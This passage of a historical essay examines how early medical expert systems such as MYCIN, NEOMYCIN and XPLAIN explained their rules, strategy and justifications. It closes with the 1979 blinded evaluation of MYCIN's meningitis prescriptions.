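Only the fifth condition is a medical reason to suspect these organisms. The first three describe the situation in which the rule applies. The fourth, an age check, keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN drops a rule at the first condition that fails, so the age check works only if it comes before the question about alcohol. Swapping the two would not change the rule's logical meaning or its conclusions, but MYCIN would then ask about alcoholism even when the patient is a child.

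A student who reads the printed rule could conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor for pneumococcal meningitis. GUIDON made the opposite mistake with the *Neisseria* rule, treating age as a screen when it was evidence. An age condition looks the same in either role. Clancey noticed that the rule writers were also inconsistent about screening. They sometimes put it in a separate rule, such as one that a patient who has had no surgery has had no heart surgery. That rule is true by definition, but the one about age and alcohol is only usually true, and he suggests that it should have carried a certainty factor.

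The second condition reflects the principle that circumstantial evidence remains relevant after hard evidence arrives. If the laboratory has seen an organism, RULE535 does not apply, but a companion rule still counts alcoholism as evidence and gives it less weight. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, found this principle built into 40 pairs of rules but never stated explicitly. A user could have read all 80 rules without MYCIN explaining why they came in pairs.

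Once Clancey had identified what each condition did, he could produce much better explanations, as he demonstrated with a program covering MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program removed the conditions that screened out questions or described the context, leaving just one in most rules. It then restated that condition as a step in the general process of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies, and causes symptoms. For RULE535, the program explained that an alcoholic may breathe in secretions, which lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs, and that an alcoholic is a compromised host and so more susceptible to infection.

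The reader still has to know that the pneumococcus commonly lives in the mouth and throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. The program also had to be given in advance the information about which conditions were screens and which were context, because it could not infer this from the rules alone.

If more than one condition remained, all but one of them restricted the main piece of evidence. For example, a rash of small spots called petechiae suggests *Neisseria*, but the rule also requires that the patient does not have leukaemia. This condition excludes leukaemia as another cause of the rash, but a careless explanation would treat the absence of leukaemia as further evidence for *Neisseria*.

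Clancey decided against rewriting the rules to include the causal steps because he thought it would make the program a worse diagnostician. Physicians can't directly confirm many of these steps. They often infer the route of infection from the diagnosis, as when they decide that a patient has pneumonia and conclude that the bacteria in the blood must have come from the lungs. A program that tried to establish the route first would be working in the wrong order. Clancey therefore concluded that a program should store its justifications separately from its diagnostic rules, even though the two would overlap.

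### Why one thing comes before another

Some of MYCIN's strategy was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. RULE535 makes the interpreter determine whether the infection is meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then consider particular organisms. The rule's author was starting with a broad category and narrowing it, a plan that Clancey calls top-down refinement. MYCIN could print RULE535 if the user asked why it wanted to know about meningitis, but it could not explain why it considered meningitis before bacteria.

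Clancey recovered the larger plan by drawing the rules as a tree below the rule that starts every consultation, and listing the goals in the order in which the interpreter finished with them. MYCIN first determined whether there was an infection and what type it was. It then looked for contaminated cultures, decided which cultures showed significant growth, and tried to identify the organisms in them. Next it considered organisms that the laboratory had not seen but the treatment might still need to cover, narrowing from meningitis to bacterial meningitis to individual bacteria. This is a sensible procedure that an experienced physician might have recognised, but it was not written anywhere in the program.

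Some of the order in which MYCIN tried its rules had no medical purpose. When several rules could help settle the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Clancey's 1981 report describes this order as "fixed, but completely arbitrary". In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was an alcoholic, whether he had caught meningitis in hospital, whether he had symptoms of two particular infections, and only then whether he had had his spleen removed. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both concerned the pneumococcus. A physician would probably have asked them together, but MYCIN asked three unrelated questions in between.

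A user could ask why MYCIN considered meningitis before bacteria, or why it asked about alcohol before the spleen. The first order had a medical reason, which the rule's author knew but had not put in the program. The second depended only on which rule someone had typed in first. The rule trace recorded both orders accurately but did not show which was deliberate. A student who tried to learn diagnosis by watching MYCIN might therefore have looked for a medical reason behind every question.

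Strategy also includes principles for handling missing evidence. When an organism's need for oxygen is unknown and its culture is more than two days old, RULE086 gives equal support (.5) to two types of organism, because a slow-growing organism may not have shown itself yet. The general principle is that if nothing is visible, one should consider causes that would not be visible. MYCIN tried RULE086 only after the ordinary rules about oxygen had failed to reach a conclusion. Clancey doubted that students needed to be told such principles, because most are either common sense or very hard to think about without an example.

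### Meta-rules

Davis had already given MYCIN a way to order its rules deliberately, using what he called meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first or leave out. Clancey's example is Meta-Rule 002: if the infection is a pelvic abscess, there is suggestive evidence (.4) that rules mentioning the Enterobacteriaceae should come before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The interpreter applied meta-rules just before it tried the ordinary rules for a goal, so a meta-rule could change the order of MYCIN's questions.

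An explanation facility with access to Meta-Rule 002 could at least print it when a user asked about the order in which rules were tried. Clancey thought this was insufficient because the meta-rule had the same gaps as the medical rules. It omits both the fact that Enterobacteriaceae cause more pelvic infections than gram-positive rods do and the principle that a physician should consider common causes first. Other infections have other common causes and would need their own meta-rules, each applying the principle without stating it. A teacher could use these meta-rules as examples of the principle, but the program still could not explain what they had in common.

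MYCIN could not have used a single meta-rule telling it to try common causes first, because nothing in its knowledge base marked some causes as common. Clancey pointed out in 1986 that MYCIN also didn't consistently distinguish findings from diagnoses, or causes of a disease from its subtypes. Someone had to add these distinctions to the knowledge base before anyone could state the strategy in general terms.

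Some other programs of the time used numbers to decide what to do first, and these were no easier to explain. MOLGEN, a program that planned genetics experiments, gave each of its tasks a priority. It was meant to look for differences first, use them to sketch an abstract plan, and then refine the plan. But an explanation facility would have had access only to the priorities, so it could have told the user that one task came before another because its number was higher, but not why its number was higher.

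### NEOMYCIN and strategic explanations

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a program called NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical knowledge. They got much of the strategy from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, whose interviews and classes they recorded in 1980. In one class, Beckett interrupted a student who was asking a patient detailed questions about a sore throat, and advised asking a few general questions before "zeroing in". He also warned students not to leave out "the important things on top". Clancey noticed that this advice contained hardly any medical terms, so a program could apply it to any disease.

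NEOMYCIN organised the strategy into tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, each with a set of meta-rules for carrying it out. A meta-rule might ask the user a question, apply a medical rule, or begin another task. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 30 tasks and 74 meta-rules, none of which mentions medicine. The medical facts were in a separate knowledge base, which classified diseases and recorded how they related to one another and to the symptoms.

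Under one of its meta-rules, NEOMYCIN pursued a disease's unusual causes, if there were any. When it was considering bacterial meningitis, it applied the rule as follows.

1. It looked up the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis and found the gram-negative rods, the Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*.
2. It added these to its list of hypotheses and took them up one at a time.
3. For the gram-negative rods, it found that leukopenia was relevant.
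4. Before asking about leukopenia, it asked the more general question of whether the patient was a compromised host.

NEOMYCIN could avoid several specific questions by asking a general one first. In Clancey and Letsinger's sample case, the program is trying to determine whether the patient has leukaemia, because this would raise the risk of a fungal infection. It starts by asking whether he is a compromised host. A "no" would have ruled out immunosuppression, and therefore leukaemia. The user answers "yes", so NEOMYCIN asks about immunosuppression and establishes that the patient has leukaemia.

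NEOMYCIN also approached diagnosis differently from MYCIN. MYCIN could work down from infection to organism because it covered only a few diseases and its user had usually already decided to investigate meningitis or a blood infection. A physician seeing a new patient has to start with symptoms such as a headache and a stiff neck. In NEOMYCIN, findings like these could immediately suggest a hypothesis. The program then moved up its disease classification to consider broader alternatives, such as injury or cancer, before moving down to more specific causes.

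NEOMYCIN's explanation facility worked much like MYCIN's, but it went up through tasks instead of medical goals. In one session, the patient is a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. It replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received and develop its list of possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characterising feature of a headache. When the user types WHY again, it replies that it is trying to thoroughly consider any recent findings. A third WHY takes it up to the task of gathering information about the patient's main complaint.

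To produce these answers, the program recorded each task it began and each meta-rule that succeeded, along with the finding or hypothesis involved. For the first WHY, it looked up the task that had led to the question and printed a description of it. It then printed the condition of the meta-rule responsible, filling in "headache" and "severity" from the record. If the user typed ABSTRACT, it replaced these words with references to a recent finding and a characterising feature, so that the user saw a general strategy that could apply to other patients.

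NEOMYCIN could explain the same task, such as testing a hypothesis, differently at different times. When it asked whether the patient had a fever, it explained that it was testing for an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, it asked about a particular biopsy finding and explained that it was testing for tuberculosis and that this finding made tuberculosis more likely. The explanations differed because the program used one meta-rule for strong associations and another for weaker evidence. A user who typed HOW could see a task's completed, current and remaining steps.

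NEOMYCIN could also explain questions that no medical rule called for. When it asked whether the patient had recently been in hospital, it explained that it was asking general questions about her past to complete the diagnostic information. MYCIN had separate code for its fixed opening questions, but NEOMYCIN needed none for this because general questions were part of its strategy.

Hasling and colleagues found that this worked only if tasks and meta-rules controlled everything the program did. Whenever some of the control remained in ordinary code, the explanations skipped a step. They therefore rewrote two of MYCIN's basic functions, acquiring data and applying rules, as tasks with their own meta-rules. They also report that users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategic explanations, but give no figures from their trials.

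NEOMYCIN could state that it was following a meta-rule, but it still could not give the reason for that meta-rule or for its place in the order. For example, it considered alternatives at the same level of the classification before moving down to more specific diseases. The order of its meta-rules hid this preference, just as the order of MYCIN's conditions had hidden MYCIN's preference. Clancey accepted in 1986 that there was "apparently no end to this criticism".

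The project also did little about support. Clancey chose to concentrate on structure and strategy, which he thought were limited enough to cover thoroughly, and called explanations of support a "bottomless pit". When he applied his framework to several other expert systems in 1983, he found that none of them represented the support for their rules. William Swartout's XPLAIN, which drew on general principles of the subject in its explanations, was an early attempt to represent that support.

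### Whether experts think this way

Physicians seem to skip most of these steps when they diagnose a patient. A physician who refuses to give a four-year-old tetracycline is probably not thinking about chelation, and Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. If experts manage without these steps, it is not obvious that MYCIN lost anything by omitting them.

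Clancey agrees that the experts had not consciously worked through the steps and then left them out of the rules. He argues that experts can stop thinking about the steps because they are the same for every patient. Chelation works the same way in every child, so there is no need to check it each time. But the person asking for an explanation may never have learned the steps. Students need them to remember the rule and connect it with what they already know, and even specialists need them when an unusual case calls for an exception. This is a good answer for support, meaning why a rule is right, because an expert's thoughts during a routine case are a poor guide to what an explanation should include.

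The objection is harder to answer for strategy. Beckett may have given his students good general advice without following it himself when he saw patients. Clancey responds that he does not claim that people reason through general statements every time, or even that they notice the patterns NEOMYCIN's meta-rules describe. Some of those patterns, such as considering what must precede a disease before considering its effects, may be habits physicians are unaware of.

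In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) asks whom NEOMYCIN models. The question is hard to answer because experts' knowledge is mostly tied to particular diseases and novices do not always know the right procedures. He compares the diagnostic strategy to a grammar. People can speak grammatically without thinking about the rules, and a linguist can still describe the regularities in what they say. Similarly, NEOMYCIN's meta-rules could describe the order in which a good diagnostician asks questions without describing what the diagnostician is thinking.

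There was little evidence that physicians' questions follow this grammar. Clancey analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student, who clearly followed the procedure Beckett taught in class. This shows that at least one person could learn the procedure, and Clancey acknowledged that other students might not find it useful.

None of this affects what the strategic explanations reveal about NEOMYCIN itself. Scott and colleagues make clear that MYCIN's builders had never required a consultation program to imitate a human mind. NEOMYCIN chose its questions by applying the meta-rules it cited in its explanations, such as asking a general question before a specific one, whether or not a physician would have chosen them for the same reasons.

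## Recording the reasons behind a program's design

MYCIN could print any of its rules but could not explain why a rule was right, and NEOMYCIN did little to change that. William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the problem to the way people write programs. His 1981 paper *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* argued that the knowledge needed to justify a program is the knowledge its author used to write it. Because the program runs just as well without this knowledge, the author never records it. Swartout compared the finished program to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

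Even a better English translation of a program's code cannot give the reason for a step if that reason is not in the code. A record of a run cannot give it either, because it contains only the steps the code carried out. A programmer could write out the reasons and attach them to the code as ready-made text, but would then have to foresee every question and revise the text whenever the code changed. Swartout instead had another program write the code from general facts and principles and record how it did so.

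### What the old code could explain

Swartout tried this on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program by Pauker, Silverman and Gorry, whose 1973 paper had influenced the MYCIN group. Digitalis is a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. An effective dose is close to a toxic one, and some patients are much more sensitive than others. The advisor therefore lowered the dose for patients with risk factors such as a high level of calcium in the blood (serum calcium), and later adjusted it according to how the patient had responded.

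In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some questions were about the program's methods, and the advisor's explanation facility could have answered those. In others, users asked for a justification. One wanted to know why the dose should come down temporarily, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Users were also unsure about terms. One user, answering the program's question about whether the patient's renal function was stable, wondered if "stable" included kidneys that were working badly but not getting worse, which it did. The trials were informal and had no formal analysis, but they showed that people asked for reasons the advisor did not have.

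The advisor's explanation facility, which Swartout had added in 1977, translated the code into English. In its translation of the calcium check, if the level is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) to the "reasons of reduction". The user had to work out that the program would use the 0.75 to lower the dose. The list of reasons was for bookkeeping and held only the names of conditions, not why they mattered.

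### A program that writes the program

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) fully describes the new system, which keeps facts about the subject separate from principles for acting on them.

The facts are in the domain model, a network of causes and effects. It records, for example, that extra digitalis, high serum calcium and low serum potassium each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a disturbance of the heartbeat. The model marks fibrillation as dangerous but contains nothing about how to prevent it. Swartout compares these facts to what medical students learn in their first two years, and the domain principles to the procedures they pick up over the next two by watching experienced physicians.

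The principle for anticipating toxicity has three parts:

- The goal is to anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- The domain rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model. A finding causes a dangerous change, and an increased level of the drug causes the same change.
- The prototype method is a procedure with blanks. If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose of the drug; otherwise, maintain it.

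This principle is not specific to digitalis or calcium, so a program about another drug could use it with a different domain model. XPLAIN's automatic programmer, the Writer, turned the principle into code for the advisor as follows.

1. The Writer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into more specific goals. One of them was to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
2. It found the principle whose goal matched.
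3. It searched the domain model for the pattern. High serum calcium fitted, because both it and extra digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation. Low serum potassium fitted for the same reason.
4. It filled in the prototype method for each match. One copy was to reduce the dose of digitalis if serum calcium is high.
5. It worked out what the program should do for a patient with more than one of these findings.
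6. It broke down the remaining goals, such as reducing the dose, until it reached basic operations like multiplication.

Step 5 involved medical reasoning that a reader of the finished code would not see, because the code shows little more than one multiplication after another. A patient with two risk factors might need two dose reductions or only one. The Writer used a principle that makes one reduction after another, provided that neither finding causes the other. Otherwise the patient would get two reductions for a single problem. The effects also had to add up, so that having both findings was worse than having one. The principle required each reduction to be a multiplication by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

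The Writer saved its goals and matches in a tree called the refinement structure, with the goal of administering digitalis at the top and the basic operations at the bottom. XPLAIN generated its justifications from this tree.

### Why the program asks for serum calcium

When a user answered a question with "why?", XPLAIN located the current step and moved up past any steps that only a programmer would care about. It named the goal above that step, described the causal facts that had matched the domain rationale, and finished with the step itself. In Swartout's sample session, the program asks about potassium and then about calcium. Its second explanation is shorter because it has already explained most of the causal chain.

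The table compares XPLAIN's answers with those of the old advisor.

| Question | Old advisor | XPLAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you ask for the serum calcium? | The top goal is to begin therapy. One step is to check sensitivities, and the program is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. | The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. High calcium also increases automaticity, so, as with low potassium, the program reduces the dose if it finds it. |
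| How do you check for sensitivities? | It checks calcium, potassium and four other factors in turn, then computes a "factor of alteration". | It considers findings that cause a dangerous change that extra digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose if the patient has one. The findings are high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. |

The old advisor's answer to the second question is too general to be useful, and the code for the individual checks is too detailed. An explanation between these two levels would describe what makes something a sensitivity. The programmer had done that reasoning, but it had been, in Swartout's phrase, "compiled out" of the code. XPLAIN could print it because the domain rationale amounts to a definition of a sensitivity.

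XPLAIN could also report how the program had handled a particular patient. In one example, the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

XPLAIN's answers were better because its explanation routines had more information to use, not because they produced better English. Swartout notes that the routines were not very different from the old advisor's. The added information included labels showing which steps were bookkeeping. A programmer attached such a label once, to a step in a domain principle, and all the code that the Writer generated from that step inherited it.

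### The gain and the cost

Writing the principles down exposed an error in the old advisor. It had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a sensitivity like high calcium, and had set a reduction factor of 0.67 for it. When Swartout and his colleagues tried to fit myxedema into the new system, they realised that its effect did not add to those of the other sensitivities as step 5 required. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make the heart more sensitive to it. The program should therefore have accounted for myxedema when calculating excretion.

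The old facility could accurately describe the myxedema check line by line, including the 0.67, but a physician would have found no medical claim to dispute because the code contained none. XPLAIN's method made its builders ask how myxedema affects the heart, because they had to state the effect before the Writer could use it. People still had to notice the problem and look up the answer.

This approach required stating everything explicitly, and much of Swartout's effort went into deciding how to represent the facts and principles. He first planned to record the program's design by hand, because he expected automatic programming to be too hard. He changed his mind when he found that a representation good enough to explain the program was nearly good enough to generate it. He suspected this was generally true, but XPLAIN is limited evidence for it. He left out several hard problems in automatic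 programming, such as choosing between different ways to implement a step and recovering from dead ends. XPLAIN also rebuilt only parts of the advisor, mainly those that anticipate and assess toxicity. A developer could write the rest by hand, but XPLAIN could then explain that code only by translating it, as the old facility had.

An alternative to recording the reasons is to have another program work them out from the existing code. Swartout argued that this would take just as much knowledge, since the analysing program would need its own domain model and principles of about the same size. It might also find several possible reasons for the same piece of code, with no way to tell which one the programmer had in mind.

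Swartout also wanted explanations to cover how important the advice was. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the advisor recommends giving 0.25 mg of digitalis in three hours. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m., although digitalis stays in the body so long that a few hours make little difference. XPLAIN could justify the dose, but its explanations could not show the physician that the timing was flexible.

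### Follow-up questions

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and his colleagues developed these ideas in the Explainable Expert Systems project. Neches, Swartout and Moore described the project in 1985 in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems through Explicit Models of Their Development*. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris lists three flaws in ordinary expert systems. Their rules mix different kinds of knowledge, they have no record of their own design, and they give each explanation in only one way, with no follow-up if the user does not understand.

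The project's main example was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to LISP programs. It might advise a user to replace `setq` with `setf`, another command for giving a variable a value. An ordinary expert system could have stored this advice as a single rule, but here the system derived it from general knowledge.

1. The user wants the program to be easier to maintain. A general plan for improving any characteristic of a program turns this into a goal of applying the changes that make it easier to maintain.
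2. No plan achieves that goal directly. The knowledge base divides changes into local ones, which involve a single expression, and distributed ones, which involve several places in the program. The system splits the goal accordingly.
3. There is still no plan for the local changes as a group. The knowledge base defines a change that improves maintainability as one that replaces a command with a more general one, so the system restates the goal in those terms.
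4. It looks up the changes that fit the definition and finds `setq` to `setf` among them. It has a plan for making this change.

The system stored each restatement along with the fact behind it, so it had more than a list of goals to use when a user questioned the advice. In Paris's sample dialogue, the user asks why `setq` should be replaced. The design record has six goals above the recommendation, from making that particular change up to enhancing the program. The system picks the most specific goal the user is known to share, which is making the program easier to maintain.

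The user then types "Why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal, but Paris argues that most people would be asking about the last thing they read, the claim that this change helps maintenance. The system interprets the question that way because it also records how it planned its own answers. It replies with the definition from step 3 and adds that `setf` can give a value to any "generalized variable", whereas `setq` works only with simple ones. When the user asks what a generalized variable is, the system gives a definition from the knowledge base. The user types "Huh?", and the system gives examples because it has just tried a definition.

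The question about the term resembled the 1979 question about stable kidneys, which XPLAIN could not have answered. The newer system could explain a term if someone had defined it in the knowledge base. The project used the method for three expert systems, including one for cardiologists in intensive care, but all three were small demonstrations.

### How much to tell each user

A causal explanation can contain far more steps than a particular user needs. To address this, Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, gave each concept in a causal chain numerical ratings for complexity and importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

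The main example is a chain of causes leading from an overactive parathyroid gland (hyperparathyroidism) to kidney stones. The program always mentions the first and last concepts. It includes another concept if its complexity is at least equal to the user's expertise and no more than 2 above it. A request for more detail raises the upper limit by 2. The program also includes any concept whose importance is at least 2 above the user's expertise, however simple or complex it is.

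| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP, a chemical signal | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts, cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
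| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

A user with an expertise of 3 learns only that the overactive gland causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. For a user with an expertise of 6, high blood calcium would be too simple to mention, but the program still includes it because its importance is 8. The program closes the gaps left by omitted concepts, so each explanation reads as a complete chain.

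This scheme lets a program choose what to leave out, but it is crude. A single number represents everything a user knows, and the system's builder has to assign all the complexity and importance scores. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted a later system to determine these scores itself. Their own system was a prototype without an English interface, and they report no tests with users.

XPLAIN used causal facts to write a program, but this prototype reasoned with its causal rules directly during a consultation. It therefore needed separate rules for reasoning from an effect back to a cause, as physicians do when they diagnose. One such rule infers that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down if the fluid around the fetus contains increased bilirubin, a product of that breakdown. If the user asks why, the program explains how bilirubin passes from the fetus's blood into the fluid. It adds that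 the inference is less certain in this direction because the mother's blood can also raise the bilirubin level if it gets into the fluid, for example after an injury.

This goes further than MYCIN's explanations, which gave the strength of a rule but no reason why it was not higher. The causal facts still could not determine the exact strength. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a cause *C* given an effect *E* is

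P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*E*)

Calculating P(*E*) requires knowing how common each possible cause is and how often it produces the effect. These figures are seldom available in medicine, so Wallis and Shortliffe thought it more realistic to ask the expert for the strength, as MYCIN's builders had done.

### Where the justifications stop

Every justification in these systems ends in something the builders entered and the program takes as given. XPLAIN's answer about calcium rests on the fact that high calcium increases automaticity, which the domain model includes as a link without further support. The principle of giving less of a drug to a sensitive patient, which Swartout describes as common sense, is also a starting point.

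Both the old advisor and the XPLAIN version could report their numbers, but neither could justify them. The old advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was above 10, while the XPLAIN version used a threshold of 11 and a multiplier of 0.8. When the Writer needed numerical weights, it prompted the developer for them. To assess toxicity, for example, the program scored highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific signs, multiplied the scores by 4, 2 and 1, and added the results. XPLAIN could print this formula with its weights. The domain model classified the signs but contained no reason for the weights.

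Some gaps existed only because the work was unfinished. For instance, XPLAIN could not explain the conditions in step 5, although Swartout thought physicians should be able to ask whether two effects are additive. Filling such gaps would not end the regress that Clancey met with the tetracycline rule, because any fact added to support another needs support of its own.

It still matters where a justification stops, because a physician can look up whether high calcium increases automaticity, but no textbook lists the old advisor's reduction factor. The same facts about digitalis supported both the code that anticipates toxicity and the code that assesses it, so a reader who checked a fact once had checked it for both. A mistake in a shared fact would also affect both. If the builders had wrongly recorded that myxedema increases automaticity, the Writer could have matched it to the toxicity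 principle, and XPLAIN would have printed a justification as fluent as the one for calcium.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. The kidney stone chain leaves out that parathyroid hormone also makes the kidneys retain calcium, which works against the rise in urinary calcium. Wallis and Shortliffe simplified the chain deliberately and say so, but a user who saw only the program's explanation would have no reason to suspect an opposing effect.

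Paris claims that explanations generated from the knowledge base are guaranteed to be accurate, but her own example shows that they can only be guaranteed to match what the system contains. She acknowledges that some programmers will disagree that replacing `setq` with `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that the rationale at least helps them understand the recommendation. They can see that it assumes more general commands are easier to maintain, but that assumption is stored in the system only as a definition, with no argument to support it.

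## Questions left to people outside the system

Where a program's justifications stop, someone outside it has to vouch for the rest. MYCIN's stopped at the individual rule. Its explanations were therefore adequate only if somebody else could answer for the rules, which would be acceptable under an argument like this:

1. A person wrote every rule.
2. The author had a good reason for it.
3. Anyone who wanted the reason could get it from the author or from the medical literature.
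4. The program therefore only had to show which rules it had used.

This argument is a reconstruction, although some of its steps are close to what MYCIN's builders wrote. It was at least plausible for MYCIN, whose rules were written by people, unlike the decision logic of a learned classifier.

### What the builders wrote

Scott and colleagues thought that printing a rule was enough if the rule "adequately shows why an action was taken", but they did not explain how a programmer would know whether it did. They also described the experts' rules as "assumed to be medically valid", which is accurate because the facility did not check the medicine.

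Davis came close to the first two steps in *Explanation*. The rules came from experts trying to formalise what they knew, so he expected the rules to follow accepted ways of reasoning and be easy to understand, especially for people familiar with the subject. Claiming that users would understand the rules is weaker than claiming that the rules were right. Davis added that the group had not tried to prove his expectation formally.

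The third step has to be inferred from how the group divided the work. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers helping experts build a system that other people later use for advice. The engineers and experts might run the program to test it, but they were not its intended routine users. In an article for hospital pharmacists, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that infectious disease experts could easily update and correct the program's knowledge, and that routine clinical use would require further evaluation. Under this plan, the people taking the advice would not have to maintain the rules, because specialists would do it.

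Davis acknowledged in 1976 that the justifications and planning knowledge were missing, but he did not argue in that remark that people outside the program would supply them.

The claim that the group did not mind the gap comes from *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. It says that nobody regarded the missing justifications as a deficiency when MYCIN was first developed, for two reasons. Producing any readable explanation from a record of the program's reasoning was already difficult, and the rules were rules of thumb about matters familiar to physicians, who would supposedly follow the advice once experts had tested and certified it. Clancey, who was part of the group, co-wrote the review, so this account is partly his recollection about forty years later.

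The second reason does not fit well with the group's own condition that the physician should decide whether to follow the advice, because a physician who simply trusted a certified program would not need to decide.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April about why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The group treated his puzzle as a topic for research on explanation and teaching.

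The same assumption appears outside the MYCIN project. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, a section of an AI textbook, discusses a system that advises doctors who are legally responsible for the treatment they give. It argues that the system must be able to justify its answer as correct, and proposes letting users ask questions such as "how", which the system answers by showing how it proved the answer. The proof should convince a doctor who already accepts the knowledge base, but it gives other doctors no reason to accept that knowledge base.

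### Who was expected to answer what

Taken together, these documents suggest that the group expected different people to answer four questions.

| Question | Who was expected to answer | What MYCIN could show them |
|---|---|---|
| Is this rule right? | The rule's author or another specialist | The rule in English, with its strength |
| Is the advice good? | Outside experts rating prescriptions without knowing who wrote them | The prescription |
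| Does the advice suit this patient? | The treating physician | The rules it had used and the facts they depended on |
| Why is the program designed this way? | The programmers | Very little |

A user could not always tell which of these people to ask. Davis admits in a footnote that people had written some rules to exploit details of the rule interpreter, for example by ordering the conditions so that the program would look into certain attributes first. Nothing in the system marked these rules. A physician puzzled by one of them would probably have asked a medical specialist, although only a programmer could have answered the question.

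### The 1979 evaluation

The MYCIN group took the most care over whether the advice was good. An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the study was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blinded comparison on meningitis, in which the task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism.

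1. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. They included at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous infection.
2. MYCIN and eight people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. They could use textbooks and had no time limit.
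3. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.
4. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, wrote their own recommendation for each case. They then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

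This produced 800 ratings. The table counts the first two categories together as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
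| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, at 65%. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them received only two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers (p < .01), but this means only that the raters did not rate all ten equally, and the student's low score may account for much of the difference. The results support the view that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists, but they are weak evidence that it prescribed better.

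MYCIN tied with the physicians who had treated the patients on the number of cases that most raters found acceptable. The physicians had used more drugs, prescribing two or three in eight of the cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

In the three cases where MYCIN's prescription did not get approval from a majority of the raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone. The penicillin would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible, but many of the raters wanted broader cover until the laboratory had identified it. In one of these cases, four raters had chosen penicillin themselves, while the other four wanted a second drug with it and rated MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. The raters disagreed about how to weigh the side effects of an extra drug against the risk of missing an organism, and listing MYCIN's rules would not have settled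 that.

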